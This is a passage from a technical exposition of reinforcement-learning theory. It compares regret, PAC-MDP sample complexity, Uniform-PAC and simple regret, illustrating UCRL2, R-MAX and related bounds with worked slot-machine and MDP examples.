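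The proof compares the real machines with an altered pair in which the worse machine pays slightly more than 0.6. A player who has pulled that machine only $s$ times may not be able to tell the two situations apart. Results that would make the player give up on the machine occur in the altered situation with probability roughly $e^{-s\,\mathrm{kl}}$, and giving up there would be a mistake on nearly all of the $n$ pulls. The expected number of such mistakes is therefore about $n e^{-s\,\mathrm{kl}}$. To keep this number growing more slowly than every positive power of $n$, the player needs $s$ to be at least about $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$. The player has to make these pulls even when the machine really is worse.

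For the two slot machines, $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.6)$ is about 0.0204, so the right-hand side of the bound is $0.1/0.0204 \approx 4.9$. Multiplying by $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ gives about 34, twice the regret of the player who explored for 200 pulls and then committed.

This does not contradict the theorem, which sets a minimum only in the limit, not at 1,000 pulls. A rule's regret can stay below $4.9 \ln n$ by a fixed amount, or by any amount that grows more slowly than $\ln n$. For example, some upper bounds contain $\ln(n\Delta^2)$ where the UCB bound has $\ln n$. With a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 pulls, $\ln(n\Delta^2)$ is about 2.3 and $\ln n$ is about 6.9, so the logarithm is two-thirds smaller. The difference becomes negligible relative to $\ln n$ as $n$ grows.

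The theorem also covers only rules that learn on every instance, meaning that the expected number of pulls of an inferior machine grows more slowly than every positive power of $n$, whatever the payoff rates. The player who tries each machine 100 times fails this condition, because a fixed 7.7% chance of committing to the wrong machine makes the expected number of inferior pulls grow in proportion to $n$. The rule "always pull the left machine" also fails. It has zero regret when the left machine is better, so without the condition it would be a counterexample to any positive lower bound.

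KL-UCB, a variant of UCB that uses $\mathrm{kl}$ to calculate its optimistic scores, does satisfy this condition and can bring the constant in front of $\ln n$ as close to the Lai–Robbins value as one likes.

Both the UCB bound and the Lai–Robbins bound grow without limit as the gap approaches zero, but actual regret doesn't, because over $n$ pulls a machine with gap $\Delta$ can add at most $n\Delta$ to the regret. With a gap of 0.001, 1,000 wrong choices lose only one payoff on average. The hardest gaps for a game of length $n$ are around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is too small to detect quickly but large enough for the losses to add up. For $A$ machines, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee across all payoff rates is of order $\sqrt{An}$, which is called the minimax rate.

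### Learning in a Markov decision process

In an MDP, a poor action can reduce later rewards as well as the immediate one, because it can leave the agent in a poor state. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) studied this loss over a single run without resets. They define the agent's regret after $T$ steps as $T\rho^\star$ minus the total reward it received, where $\rho^\star$ is the highest achievable long-run average reward per step.

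This regret depends on how hard it is to get from one state to another. Jaksch and colleagues measure the difficulty by the diameter,

$$D = \max_{s\ne s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps needed to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

The diameter $D$ is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another, when the fastest policy is used for each pair of states. In the example of the machine with ten states of repair, a repair takes the machine from the worst state to the best in one step. Going from the best state to the worst takes as long as the machine needs to wear out, so the diameter is at least that long.

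The UCRL2 algorithm applies the idea behind upper confidence bounds to whole environments. It estimates the reward and transition probabilities for each action in each state, then forms a confidence set of every MDP statistically compatible with the data. The set is wide where the agent has little experience and narrows as the agent gains more.

UCRL2 then searches this set for the MDP with the highest average reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it. To find this optimistic MDP, it shifts as much probability as the confidence set allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. The agent keeps the policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. It then updates its estimates and plans again.

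With high probability the true environment is in the confidence set, so the policy's reward in the optimistic MDP is at least about as high as the optimal reward in the true environment. The agent's loss is therefore at most roughly the difference between the policy's reward in the optimistic MDP and its reward in the true environment. If this difference is large, the policy must have relied on a poor estimate, and following the policy supplies data that improve that estimate.

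The diameter limits the damage that a wrong transition probability can do. If one state were worth more than $D$ rewards more than another, the agent could travel to the better state in $D$ steps on average and give up at most $D$ rewards on the way, since each reward lies between 0 and 1. The values of two states can therefore differ by at most $D$. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, and adding up their effects gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

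$$R_T \le 34\,D S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions in each state, $T$ the number of steps and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. Ignoring the logarithm, the regret bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on average loss per step halves when the run is four times as long.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently large problems, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some environment. The upper bound for UCRL2 therefore grows with $A$ and $T$ at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, but its dependence on $D$ and $S$ could be improved by a factor of up to $\sqrt{DS}$.

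The constants in the upper bound make it a poor forecast of actual regret. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 20 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the run reaches about 2.3 billion steps. It is still useful for identifying which features of an environment increase regret and how fast regret can grow. The bound also requires a finite diameter. If the environment contains a trap that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers its reward, $D$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

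### The minimax rate with episodes

Resets make the analysis sharper. In the setting that Chen and colleagues treat in most detail in their monograph of November 2026, the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode. If $\pi_k$ is the policy used in episode $k$, and $x_k$ is the starting state, the regret is

$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[V^\star(x_k) - V^{\pi_k}(x_k)\bigr],$$

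where $V^\star$ and $V^{\pi_k}$ are the values of the optimal policy and of the agent's policy at the start of the episode. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{S A H^3 K},\ HK\right\}.$$

The second term is the largest possible loss, one reward on each of the $H$ steps in all $K$ episodes. It is the smaller term when there are fewer than about $SAH$ episodes, so in the worst case an agent may learn almost nothing useful in that time.

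A small environment shows where the other term comes from. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and lasts until the episode ends. Every action in the rewarding state carries a risk of about $1/H$ of moving to the other state. At each step of the episode, one action is safer than the rest by an amount of order $\varepsilon/H^2$. An agent that keeps missing the safer actions loses a reward of order $\varepsilon$ per episode, but needs about $AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to identify them. The hardest case for $K$ episodes has $\varepsilon$ about $\sqrt{AH^3/K}$, so that the episodes run out just as the agent could begin to identify the safer actions. The loss over all $K$ episodes is then about $\sqrt{AH^3K}$. Combining $S/2$ separate copies of this problem into one environment, with each episode starting in a random copy, adds the factor $S$ under the square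 root.

Two algorithms reach this rate by optimistic planning. UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration) estimates the transition probabilities and calculates values backwards from the last step, adding a bonus for uncertainty at each step. Its regret bound contains an extra term of order $S^2AH^3$, so the guarantee is optimal only after about $S^3AH^3$ episodes. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, that is 16 million episodes. Nobody knows whether UCB-VI needs this many episodes to reach the optimal rate or whether the existing proof overestimates its regret. MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) updates its estimates only when the data for an action have doubled, which simplifies the statistical dependence between estimates and plans. Its guarantee matches the minimax rate for every number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

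For the same example, the rate is $400\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. After 40,000 episodes, the average loss is about 2 out of a possible 20 per episode, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. A short argument also converts a bound of this kind into a guarantee for finding a single near-optimal policy.

Regret is less settled without resets. In discounted problems, the minimax regret over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{SAT/(1-\gamma)^3}$, and Ji and Li give an algorithm that attains it with little memory. But their guarantee becomes optimal only after about $SA/(1-\gamma)^{13}$ steps. This improves the dependence on $S$ and $A$, yet with 10 states, 2 actions and a discount factor of 0.9 it is still about $2 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

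### Regret and total reward

When agents are compared in one environment over a fixed period, regret gives no more information than total reward. The benchmark's expected reward is the same for every agent, so subtracting an agent's expected reward from it only reverses the scale. In the slot machine game, the benchmark earns 600. A player who tries each machine 100 times earns 584 on average, and one who tries each 10 times earns 567. Their regrets are 16 and 33, so the players rank in the same order and are still 17 apart. An experimenter who only wants to know which player did better can compare their total payoffs without working out the best policy.

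The benchmark helps in judging how good a result is. Earning 584 is good when the machines pay 0.6 and 0.5, because random choice earns 550. If they paid 0.9 and 0.5, random choice would earn 700, and a player with 584 would have a regret of 316. Like total reward, however, regret does not put different tasks on the same scale. A regret of 16 is 16% of the largest possible loss in the original game but only 4% in the other.

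Regret also makes differences in growth easier to see than total reward does. Over a million pulls, the player who commits after 100 trials of each machine earns about 592,300, and the UCB player earns about 599,870. Plotted against time, their total rewards would be two almost straight lines close together. Subtracting these totals from the benchmark's 600,000 gives regrets of about 7,700 and 130. If the game were ten times longer, the first player's regret would be ten times larger, because that player stopped learning from experience after the trials, while the UCB player keeps learning and would add only about 30.

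Regret's main contribution to judging an agent's ability is a guarantee over a whole environment class, the set of environments in which a bound holds. The safe from the previous section shows why one environment is too few. Suppose an agent has 20,000 attempts and gets a reward of 1 each time it dials the right combination. An agent that learns the combination at attempt 6,000 has a regret of 5,999, while an agent whose builder stored the combination has a regret of 0. Regret on this safe alone therefore ranks the learner below an agent that cannot learn, as total reward does. Now suppose the class contains one safe for each of the 10,000 combinations. The learner's regret is at most 9,999 on any safe, while the other agent's is 20,000 on every safe but one.

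An agent therefore cannot meet a worst-case guarantee just by having the right answer for one environment built in. A worst-case measure also gives a single very hard environment as much influence as thousands of easy ones, so some theorists prefer Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over the class, weighted by a prior.

Either way, someone has to choose the class, and a wider class usually permits only a weaker guarantee. Jaksch and colleagues, for example, let the environment's rewards and transition probabilities change up to $\ell - 1$ times during the run. They restart UCRL2 on a schedule and measure regret against the best policy for each period between changes. The bound then grows as $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

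## PAC-MDP sample complexity: the number of poor decisions

Cumulative regret adds up every loss, however small, so the bounds on it grow with the length of the run. Sample complexity instead counts the steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than it could. Some algorithms keep this count below a fixed limit even if they run forever.

### Kakade's definition

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, asked at how many steps an agent is exploring instead of exploiting what it knows. Suppose the agent has reached state $s_t$ after the history $h_t$. Let $V^{\mathrm{alg}}(h_t)$ be the discounted reward it can expect from then on if it keeps running its learning algorithm, with all the further exploration that involves. The step counts as a mistake if this value is more than a margin $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value $V^\star(s_t)$. The sample complexity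 of exploration is the total number of mistakes in an endless run:

$$N_\varepsilon=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{1}\left\{V^{\mathrm{alg}}(h_t)<V^\star(s_t)-\varepsilon\right\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The definition needs a margin $\varepsilon$ because no finite amount of experience can identify the optimal policy with complete confidence, as *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) points out. Luck also affects the count, so a guarantee has to allow a small probability $\delta$ of failure. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the count stays below some polynomial in the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.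 "PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ accounts for "probably" and $\varepsilon$ for "approximately". The same polynomial must work for every MDP and starting state, and it does not depend on the length of the run.

In episodic problems, theorists count episodes instead of steps. An episode is a mistake if the agent's policy for it falls short of the optimal value by more than $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose each pull of a slot machine is a one-step episode, and two machines pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average. Pulling the worse machine falls short by 0.1, which is a mistake if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 but not if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. In the second case, a player who always pulls the worse machine makes no mistakes, but on average collects 100 fewer payoffs in 1,000 pulls than one who always pulls the better machine.

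Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not limit how bad the agent's mistakes are or when they happen. If the worse machine paid 0.1 instead of 0.5, each wrong pull would lose five times as much and still count once. A hundred wrong pulls at the start also count the same as a hundred scattered over the agent's lifetime. In the PAC theory of supervised learning, the learner makes its mistakes during training and then delivers its answer. A PAC-MDP agent has no separate training phase, so anyone supervising it may be unable to tell when it has made its last mistake.

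The comparison always starts from the state the agent has reached. An agent can therefore meet the guarantee without knowing how to act in states it never visits, and once it is in a trap, the standard drops to the best it can still do there.

Strehl and colleagues accept such a coarse measure because optimal exploration is feasible to compute only in special cases such as bandits. An agent that explores optimally collects the most discounted reward on average over a known prior. Efficient algorithms can meet the weaker requirement of acting near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

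### Another quantity with the same name

Much of the literature uses "sample complexity" for the number of samples an algorithm needs before it can output a good policy. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) gives both definitions. In policy identification, the algorithm chooses when to stop and then returns a policy that must be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. The algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes before it stops. Chen and colleagues use the term in this sense, for the number of samples needed to make the error small with high probability.

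A player who tries each of the two slot machines 135 times and picks the one that paid more is wrong a little under 5% of the time. This method of policy identification takes 270 samples. If the player then keeps playing the chosen machine, they make 135 mistakes at a margin of 0.05 in the other 95% of games, because only pulls of the worse machine count as mistakes. With a simulator, the player could take all 270 samples before the game and, with the same probability, make no mistakes in it. An algorithm that never stops to announce a policy has no policy-identification sample complexity, but it may still make few mistakes.

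An engineer who trains a controller in a simulator and then freezes it needs to know how many samples the training requires. The number of mistakes matters more for an agent that learns while it is in use.

### R-MAX

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced R-MAX in 2001, an algorithm that assumes anything unfamiliar gives the maximum reward. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. A state-action pair becomes familiar after $m$ tries, with $m$ fixed in advance. For familiar pairs, the agent estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities from those $m$ tries. It gives every other pair the highest value that any policy could have, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

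The agent then plans as if all this were true. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. R-MAX solves

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a') & \text{if } (s,a)\text{ is familiar},\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the hats mark estimates, and always takes the action with the highest $Q$. It plans again only when another pair becomes familiar, which can happen at most $SA$ times.

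The machine with ten states of repair shows how this guides exploration. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the owner has tried everything often enough except a repair at state 3. R-MAX gives that repair a value of 10. The owner's usual policy is worth 8, and running the machine down to state 3 would earn 0.5 per step on the way. If state 3 is two steps away, going there to try the repair has an estimated value of about 9, so the owner goes. If it is ten steps away, the estimate is only 6.7, so the owner keeps to the usual policy. The owner still doesn't know what the repair does, but doesn't need to, because even the best possible result would not justify the trip.

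In the safe example, every result is certain, so one try is enough and $m$ can be 1. R-MAX then tries each combination at most once and makes at most 9,999 mistakes. On the slot machines, R-MAX treats an unfamiliar machine as if it always pays, so it tries both machines $m$ times and then stays with the one that has the higher average. This is the explore-then-commit rule from the previous section, which can settle permanently on the wrong machine.

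### Why the number of mistakes is limited

At every step, R-MAX is either acting near-optimally or reasonably likely to learn something new soon. The proof compares the real environment with an imaginary one that behaves identically for familiar state-action pairs and gives the maximum reward for unfamiliar ones. The imaginary environment is at least as good as the real one. If $m$ is large enough, the agent's estimates are accurate and its plan is nearly optimal in the imaginary environment.

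The two environments differ only where the agent is unfamiliar with something. The plan therefore earns the same in both unless the agent runs into an unfamiliar pair. Let $p_t$ be the probability that this happens within the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is long enough for discounting to make later rewards negligible. Running into an unfamiliar pair can lower the agent's value, relative to the plan, by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. If the estimates, the planning and the cut-off after $H$ steps each contribute an error of at most $\eta$, then

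$$V^{\mathrm{alg}}(h_t)\ \ge\ V^\star(s_t)-3\eta-\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,p_t.$$

Now set $\eta=\varepsilon/4$. If $p_t$ is below $\eta(1-\gamma)/2$, the last term is less than $\eta$ and the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Otherwise, the agent has at least a probability of $\eta(1-\gamma)/2$ of trying an unfamiliar pair within $H$ steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, $H$ is 37 and the threshold is 1.25%, so whenever the agent is making a mistake, it has at least a 1.25% chance of trying an unfamiliar pair in the next 37 steps.

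The agent can try unfamiliar pairs at most $SAm$ times before none are left, so with 10 states and 2 actions there can be at most $20m$ successes. If each stretch of 37 steps succeeds with a probability of at least 1.25%, the agent needs at most 80 stretches per success on average, or about 3,000 steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about $60{,}000\,m$. A bound that holds with high probability is larger by a logarithmic factor.

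It remains to choose $m$. Estimating the probabilities of $S$ possible next states accurately enough takes about $S/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ tries of each pair. Putting this into the count gives the bound that Strehl and colleagues report for R-MAX, here without logarithms:

$$N_\varepsilon \lesssim \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}.$$

For the same small problem, this bound is 200 million mistakes, ignoring constants. Strehl and colleagues say that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for environments met in practice. They also analyse Delayed Q-learning, which stores a value estimate and a few counters for each state-action pair instead of a model of the environment. Its bound is $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$, which grows more slowly than the R-MAX bound with the number of states, but faster as the margin shrinks or the discount factor approaches 1. With a discount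 factor of 0.9 and a margin of 1, it is smaller than the R-MAX bound only when there are more than 100 states.

The diameter, the time needed to travel between states, appears in the regret bound for UCRL2 but in neither of these bounds. An agent that has reached a remote part of the environment is judged only on how well it does from there, so the difficulty of getting back does not add to its mistakes.

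### The best possible bound for discounted problems

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, brought the upper bound much lower and proved that it could hardly go further. Their algorithm is a variant of UCRL, which plans for the most favourable environment compatible with the data. They assumed that each action in each state leads to at most two possible next states and that the algorithm knows which two. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes is then at most of order

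$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac1\delta .$$

In the example with 10 states, this reduces 200 million to 20,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the assumption, their bound rises by a factor of about $S$, to 200,000. The journal version, Lattimore and Hutter's *Near-optimal PAC bounds for discounted MDPs*, gives a bound that grows with the number of transitions that have non-zero probability, so it is close to the best possible when each action has only a few possible results.

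Part of the improvement comes from better estimates of the probability of rare events. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves it for a state that gives none. An error in the estimated probability of leaving produces an error about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large in the estimated value. A standard inequality that ignores the variance then requires about $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ visits. But if the agent leaves on fewer than one step in ten, the outcomes vary little and their average converges faster. With $\gamma=0.9$, accounting for the variance then reduces the required number of visits by a factor of ten.

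The lower bound is that, for every learning algorithm, there is an environment in which the number of mistakes is of the same order as the upper bound with probability at least $\delta$. In this environment, the agent waits in one state for a while and then moves to another, where it chooses an action. The action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for some time, or to a bad state, which gives no reward for some time. Then the cycle repeats. One action leads to the good state with probability $\tfrac12+16\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, and all the others do so with probability $\tfrac12$. Finding the better action is a bandit problem with a gap proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, so it takes about $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ tries of each action.

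The third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the waiting state. The agent's actions there have no effect, but each step of the wait can count as a mistake, because the agent's expected reward is already too low if it is going to choose badly afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average wait is 11 steps, so one bad choice can add about a dozen mistakes to the count. "The number of poor decisions" is therefore a slightly loose description of Kakade's measure, which counts the steps at which the agent's expected reward is too low because of what its algorithm will do, now or later.

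A nearly identical formula in work on simulators counts samples instead of mistakes. *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, by Azar, Munos and Kappen, shows that about $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ samples from a simulator, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to estimate the value of every action in every state to within $\varepsilon$. This guarantee does not extend to a policy based on the estimates, which can lose more than $\varepsilon$ because small errors at many steps add up. For example, when $\gamma$ is 0.9, estimates accurate to 0.05 guarantee only a policy within 1 of optimal, by a classic result that Strehl and colleagues cite.

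### Converting one measure into another

An agent can turn a policy identification method into a full learning algorithm by running it until it stops and then always following the policy it returns. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent makes at most as many mistakes as the number of episodes it spent exploring.

Its regret can still be large. Suppose that exploring to a margin of $\varepsilon$ takes $C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, each of which loses at most $H$, now the number of steps in an episode. Every later episode may lose up to $\varepsilon$. If the exploration succeeds, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most

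$$\frac{CH}{\varepsilon^2}+\varepsilon T .$$

A smaller margin lengthens exploration but reduces later losses. With $C=H=1$ and a million episodes, a margin of 0.1 gives a regret of $100$ from exploration plus $100{,}000$ from later losses, and a margin of 0.001 gives $1{,}000{,}000+1{,}000$. At a margin of 0.01, both terms are 10,000. In general, the best margin is of order $T^{-1/3}$ and the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Constants aside, that is 10,000 at a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for algorithms whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

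The regret is larger because the agent explores and earns reward in separate phases. Algorithms with $\sqrt T$ regret keep refining their choices, so they don't need all the accuracy in advance. The agent that commits also has to know $T$ to choose its margin. If it keeps the margin of 0.01 and runs for ten million episodes, the bound rises to 110,000.

Going from regret to policy identification is easier. Suppose an agent has played $K$ episodes, with all starting states drawn from the same distribution. If we choose one of the $K$ policies it used uniformly at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is $R_K/K$, the average loss per episode. If regret is sublinear, this tends to zero, so a long enough run yields a policy as close to optimal as we like.

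For episodes of 20 steps with 10 states and 2 actions, the minimax regret over $K$ episodes is about $400\sqrt K$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The loss per episode therefore falls to 1 after 160,000 episodes, but only on average. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds ten times its mean with probability at most 1/10.
Reducing the average loss to 0.1 would therefore be enough to be 90% sure of a policy within 1 of optimal, but this takes 16 million episodes.

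Testing several policies takes far fewer episodes. After 640,000 episodes the average loss is 0.5, so at least half of the policies are within 1 of optimal. The chance that four policies drawn at random all fall outside that range is at most one in sixteen, and tens of thousands of further episodes are enough to tell roughly which of the four does best.

Random selection can still waste what the agent has learned. The player who tries each slot machine 100 times and then commits has a regret of about 16 in 1,000 pulls, so a pull chosen at random has about a 16% chance of being of the worse machine. The player's final choice is wrong only 7.7% of the time. But random selection requires no knowledge of how the algorithm works, or of whether its latest policy is one of its better ones.

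A bound on the number of mistakes can be used the same way. If an agent makes at most $N$ mistakes and we run it for $10N$ episodes, then the policy from a randomly chosen episode will be within the margin at least 90% of the time.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) worked out how PAC and regret guarantees relate in episodic problems. A PAC guarantee for a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ allows linear regret, because the agent may lose almost $\varepsilon$ in every episode without any episode counting as a mistake. With a margin of 0.01, regret can reach nearly 10,000 over a million episodes.

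Many real algorithms have this weakness. R-MAX uses only the first $m$ tries of each state-action pair. If those tries made a slightly worse action look best, the agent may keep taking it forever. Ignoring later tries simplifies the proofs, because the estimates have to be reliable only a limited number of times.

An agent can have low regret and still make mistakes forever. Suppose a player pulls the better machine except at pulls 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a million pulls, this player makes 20 mistakes and loses only 2 payoffs. The UCB rule from the previous section also keeps returning to the worse machine, because its bonus for a machine grows as long as that machine goes unpulled.

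Dann and colleagues object that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In drug treatment, a rare but severe complication and a frequent minor side effect might add up to the same regret. They also note that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients. The objection about severity matters more in practice. Sublinear regret forces the worst treatments to become ever rarer, so the second objection would matter only over a very long period.

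The conflict is unavoidable for expected regret. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret in every two-machine bandit and a finite limit on its mistakes at small margins. Suppose a player facing machines that pay 0.6 and 0.5 has some positive probability $\beta$ of pulling the worse one at most $N$ times in total. If that machine's rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, it becomes the better one, but each payoff or blank from it is still at least 0.6 times as likely as before. The player therefore still pulls it at most $N$ times with a probability of at least $0.6^N\beta$, and in that case loses an average of 0.1 on every pull of the other machine. The expected regret then grows linearly, however small that probability is.

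A player who tries each machine 135 times has about a 4% chance of giving up on the machine that pays 0.7, so the expected loss is about 0.004 per pull for as long as the game lasts. To avoid this loss, a player has to keep checking the machine that looks worse, and each check is a mistake in the original game.

### Uniform-PAC

The conflict disappears if regret must be low with high probability instead of on average. Dann and colleagues call an algorithm Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of episodes that lose more than $\varepsilon$ stays below a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the problem, for all margins $\varepsilon$ at once. Such an algorithm can't stop learning when it reaches a particular margin, as an ordinary PAC algorithm can, because there is always a smaller one to meet. Only finitely many episodes lose more than any given margin, so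 the loss per episode tends to zero.

Low regret follows as well. Let $N_\varepsilon(T)$ be the number of mistakes at margin $\varepsilon$ in the first $T$ episodes. An episode that loses 0.3 is a mistake at every margin below 0.3 and at no other, so adding up the counts over all margins gives back the total loss:

$$R_T=\int_0^H N_\varepsilon(T)\,d\varepsilon .$$

If one plots the number of mistakes against the margin, regret is the area under the curve, while a PAC guarantee limits its height at a single point. Suppose $N_\varepsilon(T)$ is at most $C/\varepsilon^2$ for every margin. It also can't exceed $T$, the number of episodes. Using whichever limit is lower,

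$$R_T\le \int_0^{\sqrt{C/T}} T\,d\varepsilon+\int_{\sqrt{C/T}}^{\infty}\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\,d\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{CT}.$$

With $C=1$ and a million episodes, this bound is 2,000. The same formula for the number of mistakes gave 20,000 with the best fixed margin, because with a fixed margin we have to assume that every mistake loses the maximum and every other episode loses the whole margin.

To meet the definition, an algorithm has to keep learning and still be able to drop a bad action for good. UBEV, the algorithm that Dann and colleagues designed, does this with a different bonus for uncertainty. For an action tried $n$ times in a given state and at a given step of the episode, the bonus is proportional to

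$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln \max(e,n)+\ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The UCB bonus contains the logarithm of the total time, so it grows even when the agent is trying other actions. The double-logarithm bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried the action itself, so once the optimistic score of a bad slot machine falls below the true rate of the better one, it stays there. The double logarithm also grows very slowly, from about 2.6 at a million tries to 3.0 at a billion. In tests on randomly generated MDPs, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed essentially only in the width of the bonus. For long runs, UBEV's regret bound has the best possible dependence on the numbers of states, actions and episodes, up to logarithms, but it exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or about 4.5 for episodes of 20 steps.

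UBEV can permanently drop an action, including the optimal one. With probability up to $\delta$ the guarantee fails, and the agent may then lose reward in every episode. Its expected regret can therefore still grow linearly, as the impossibility result implies. If the length of the run, $T$, is known, setting $\delta=1/T$ limits the expected loss from failure to $H$ but makes the bonus slightly larger.

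The argument that mistakes at all margins add up to regret also depends on resets. In a single unbroken run, which is the setting of Kakade's definition, one early mistake can leave the agent in a state where even perfect behaviour earns little. The agent then keeps earning less than it would have if it had followed the best policy from the start, even though it makes no more mistakes.

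## Low losses while learning against a good final policy

An agent can lose little reward while learning and still end up with a worse policy than an agent that lost a lot. Suppose a player alternates between the two slot machines, which pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, for all 1,000 pulls and then recommends the one that paid more. Half the pulls go to the worse machine, so the player loses 50 payoffs on average. But after 500 pulls of each machine, the recommendation is wrong only about 0.07% of the time. The player who commits after 100 trials of each machine loses only about 16 payoffs, but settles on the wrong machine about 7.7% of the time. Committing early therefore cuts cumulative regret to about a third, but makes the final choice about a hundred times as likely to be wrong.

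Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proposed simple regret as a score for the recommendation alone. If $J_n$ is the machine the player recommends after $n$ pulls, the expected simple regret is

$$r_n = \mu^\star - \mathbb{E}[\mu_{J_n}].$$

With two machines, simple regret is the gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong recommendation, which gives 0.0077 for the committing player and 0.00007 for the alternating player. Unlike the error rate, simple regret accounts for how bad a wrong choice is. If the worse machine paid with probability 0.599, recommending it would hardly matter.

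Simple regret also doesn't require the player to know how good the recommendation is. In policy identification, an algorithm may stop only once it has enough evidence to certify its answer. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, point out that this is often too demanding. In a contest to find the funniest cartoon caption, for example, a winner has to be chosen even if there are too few ratings to certify one.

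The score depends on how the player divides the pulls and how the player chooses at the end. If the committing player reconsidered after 1,000 pulls and recommended whichever machine had the higher average over all the data, its error rate would fall from 7.7% to between 2% and 3%. That is still more than 30 times the alternating player's rate, because one machine has had only 100 pulls and no analysis of the data can make up for that.

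### When each criterion applies

Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the choice between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of product test. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret is the natural measure because it counts the harm to participants. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares about the one it will sell, and slightly drier skin for a volunteer is a negligible loss, so simple regret fits better.

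Bubeck and colleagues say their work began with a mismatch in computer Go. Programs such as MoGo choose a move by simulating many continuations of the game, treating each candidate move as a slot machine. Simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one, and only the move the program finally plays affects the game. Yet these programs divided their simulations using rules designed to keep cumulative regret low.

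In the medical case, which player does less harm depends on the number of later patients, because the result of the trial affects them too. Suppose that after the first 1,000 pulls, someone pulls the recommended machine $m$ more times. The total expected loss is then about $50 + 0.00007m$ for the alternating player and $16 + 0.0077m$ for the committing player. The totals are equal at about 4,500 further pulls. For a rare disease with a few hundred future patients, the committing player's trial does less harm. With a million future patients, the committing player's trial loses about 7,700 recoveries, compared with 120 for the alternating player's.

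### Why low cumulative regret limits the final choice

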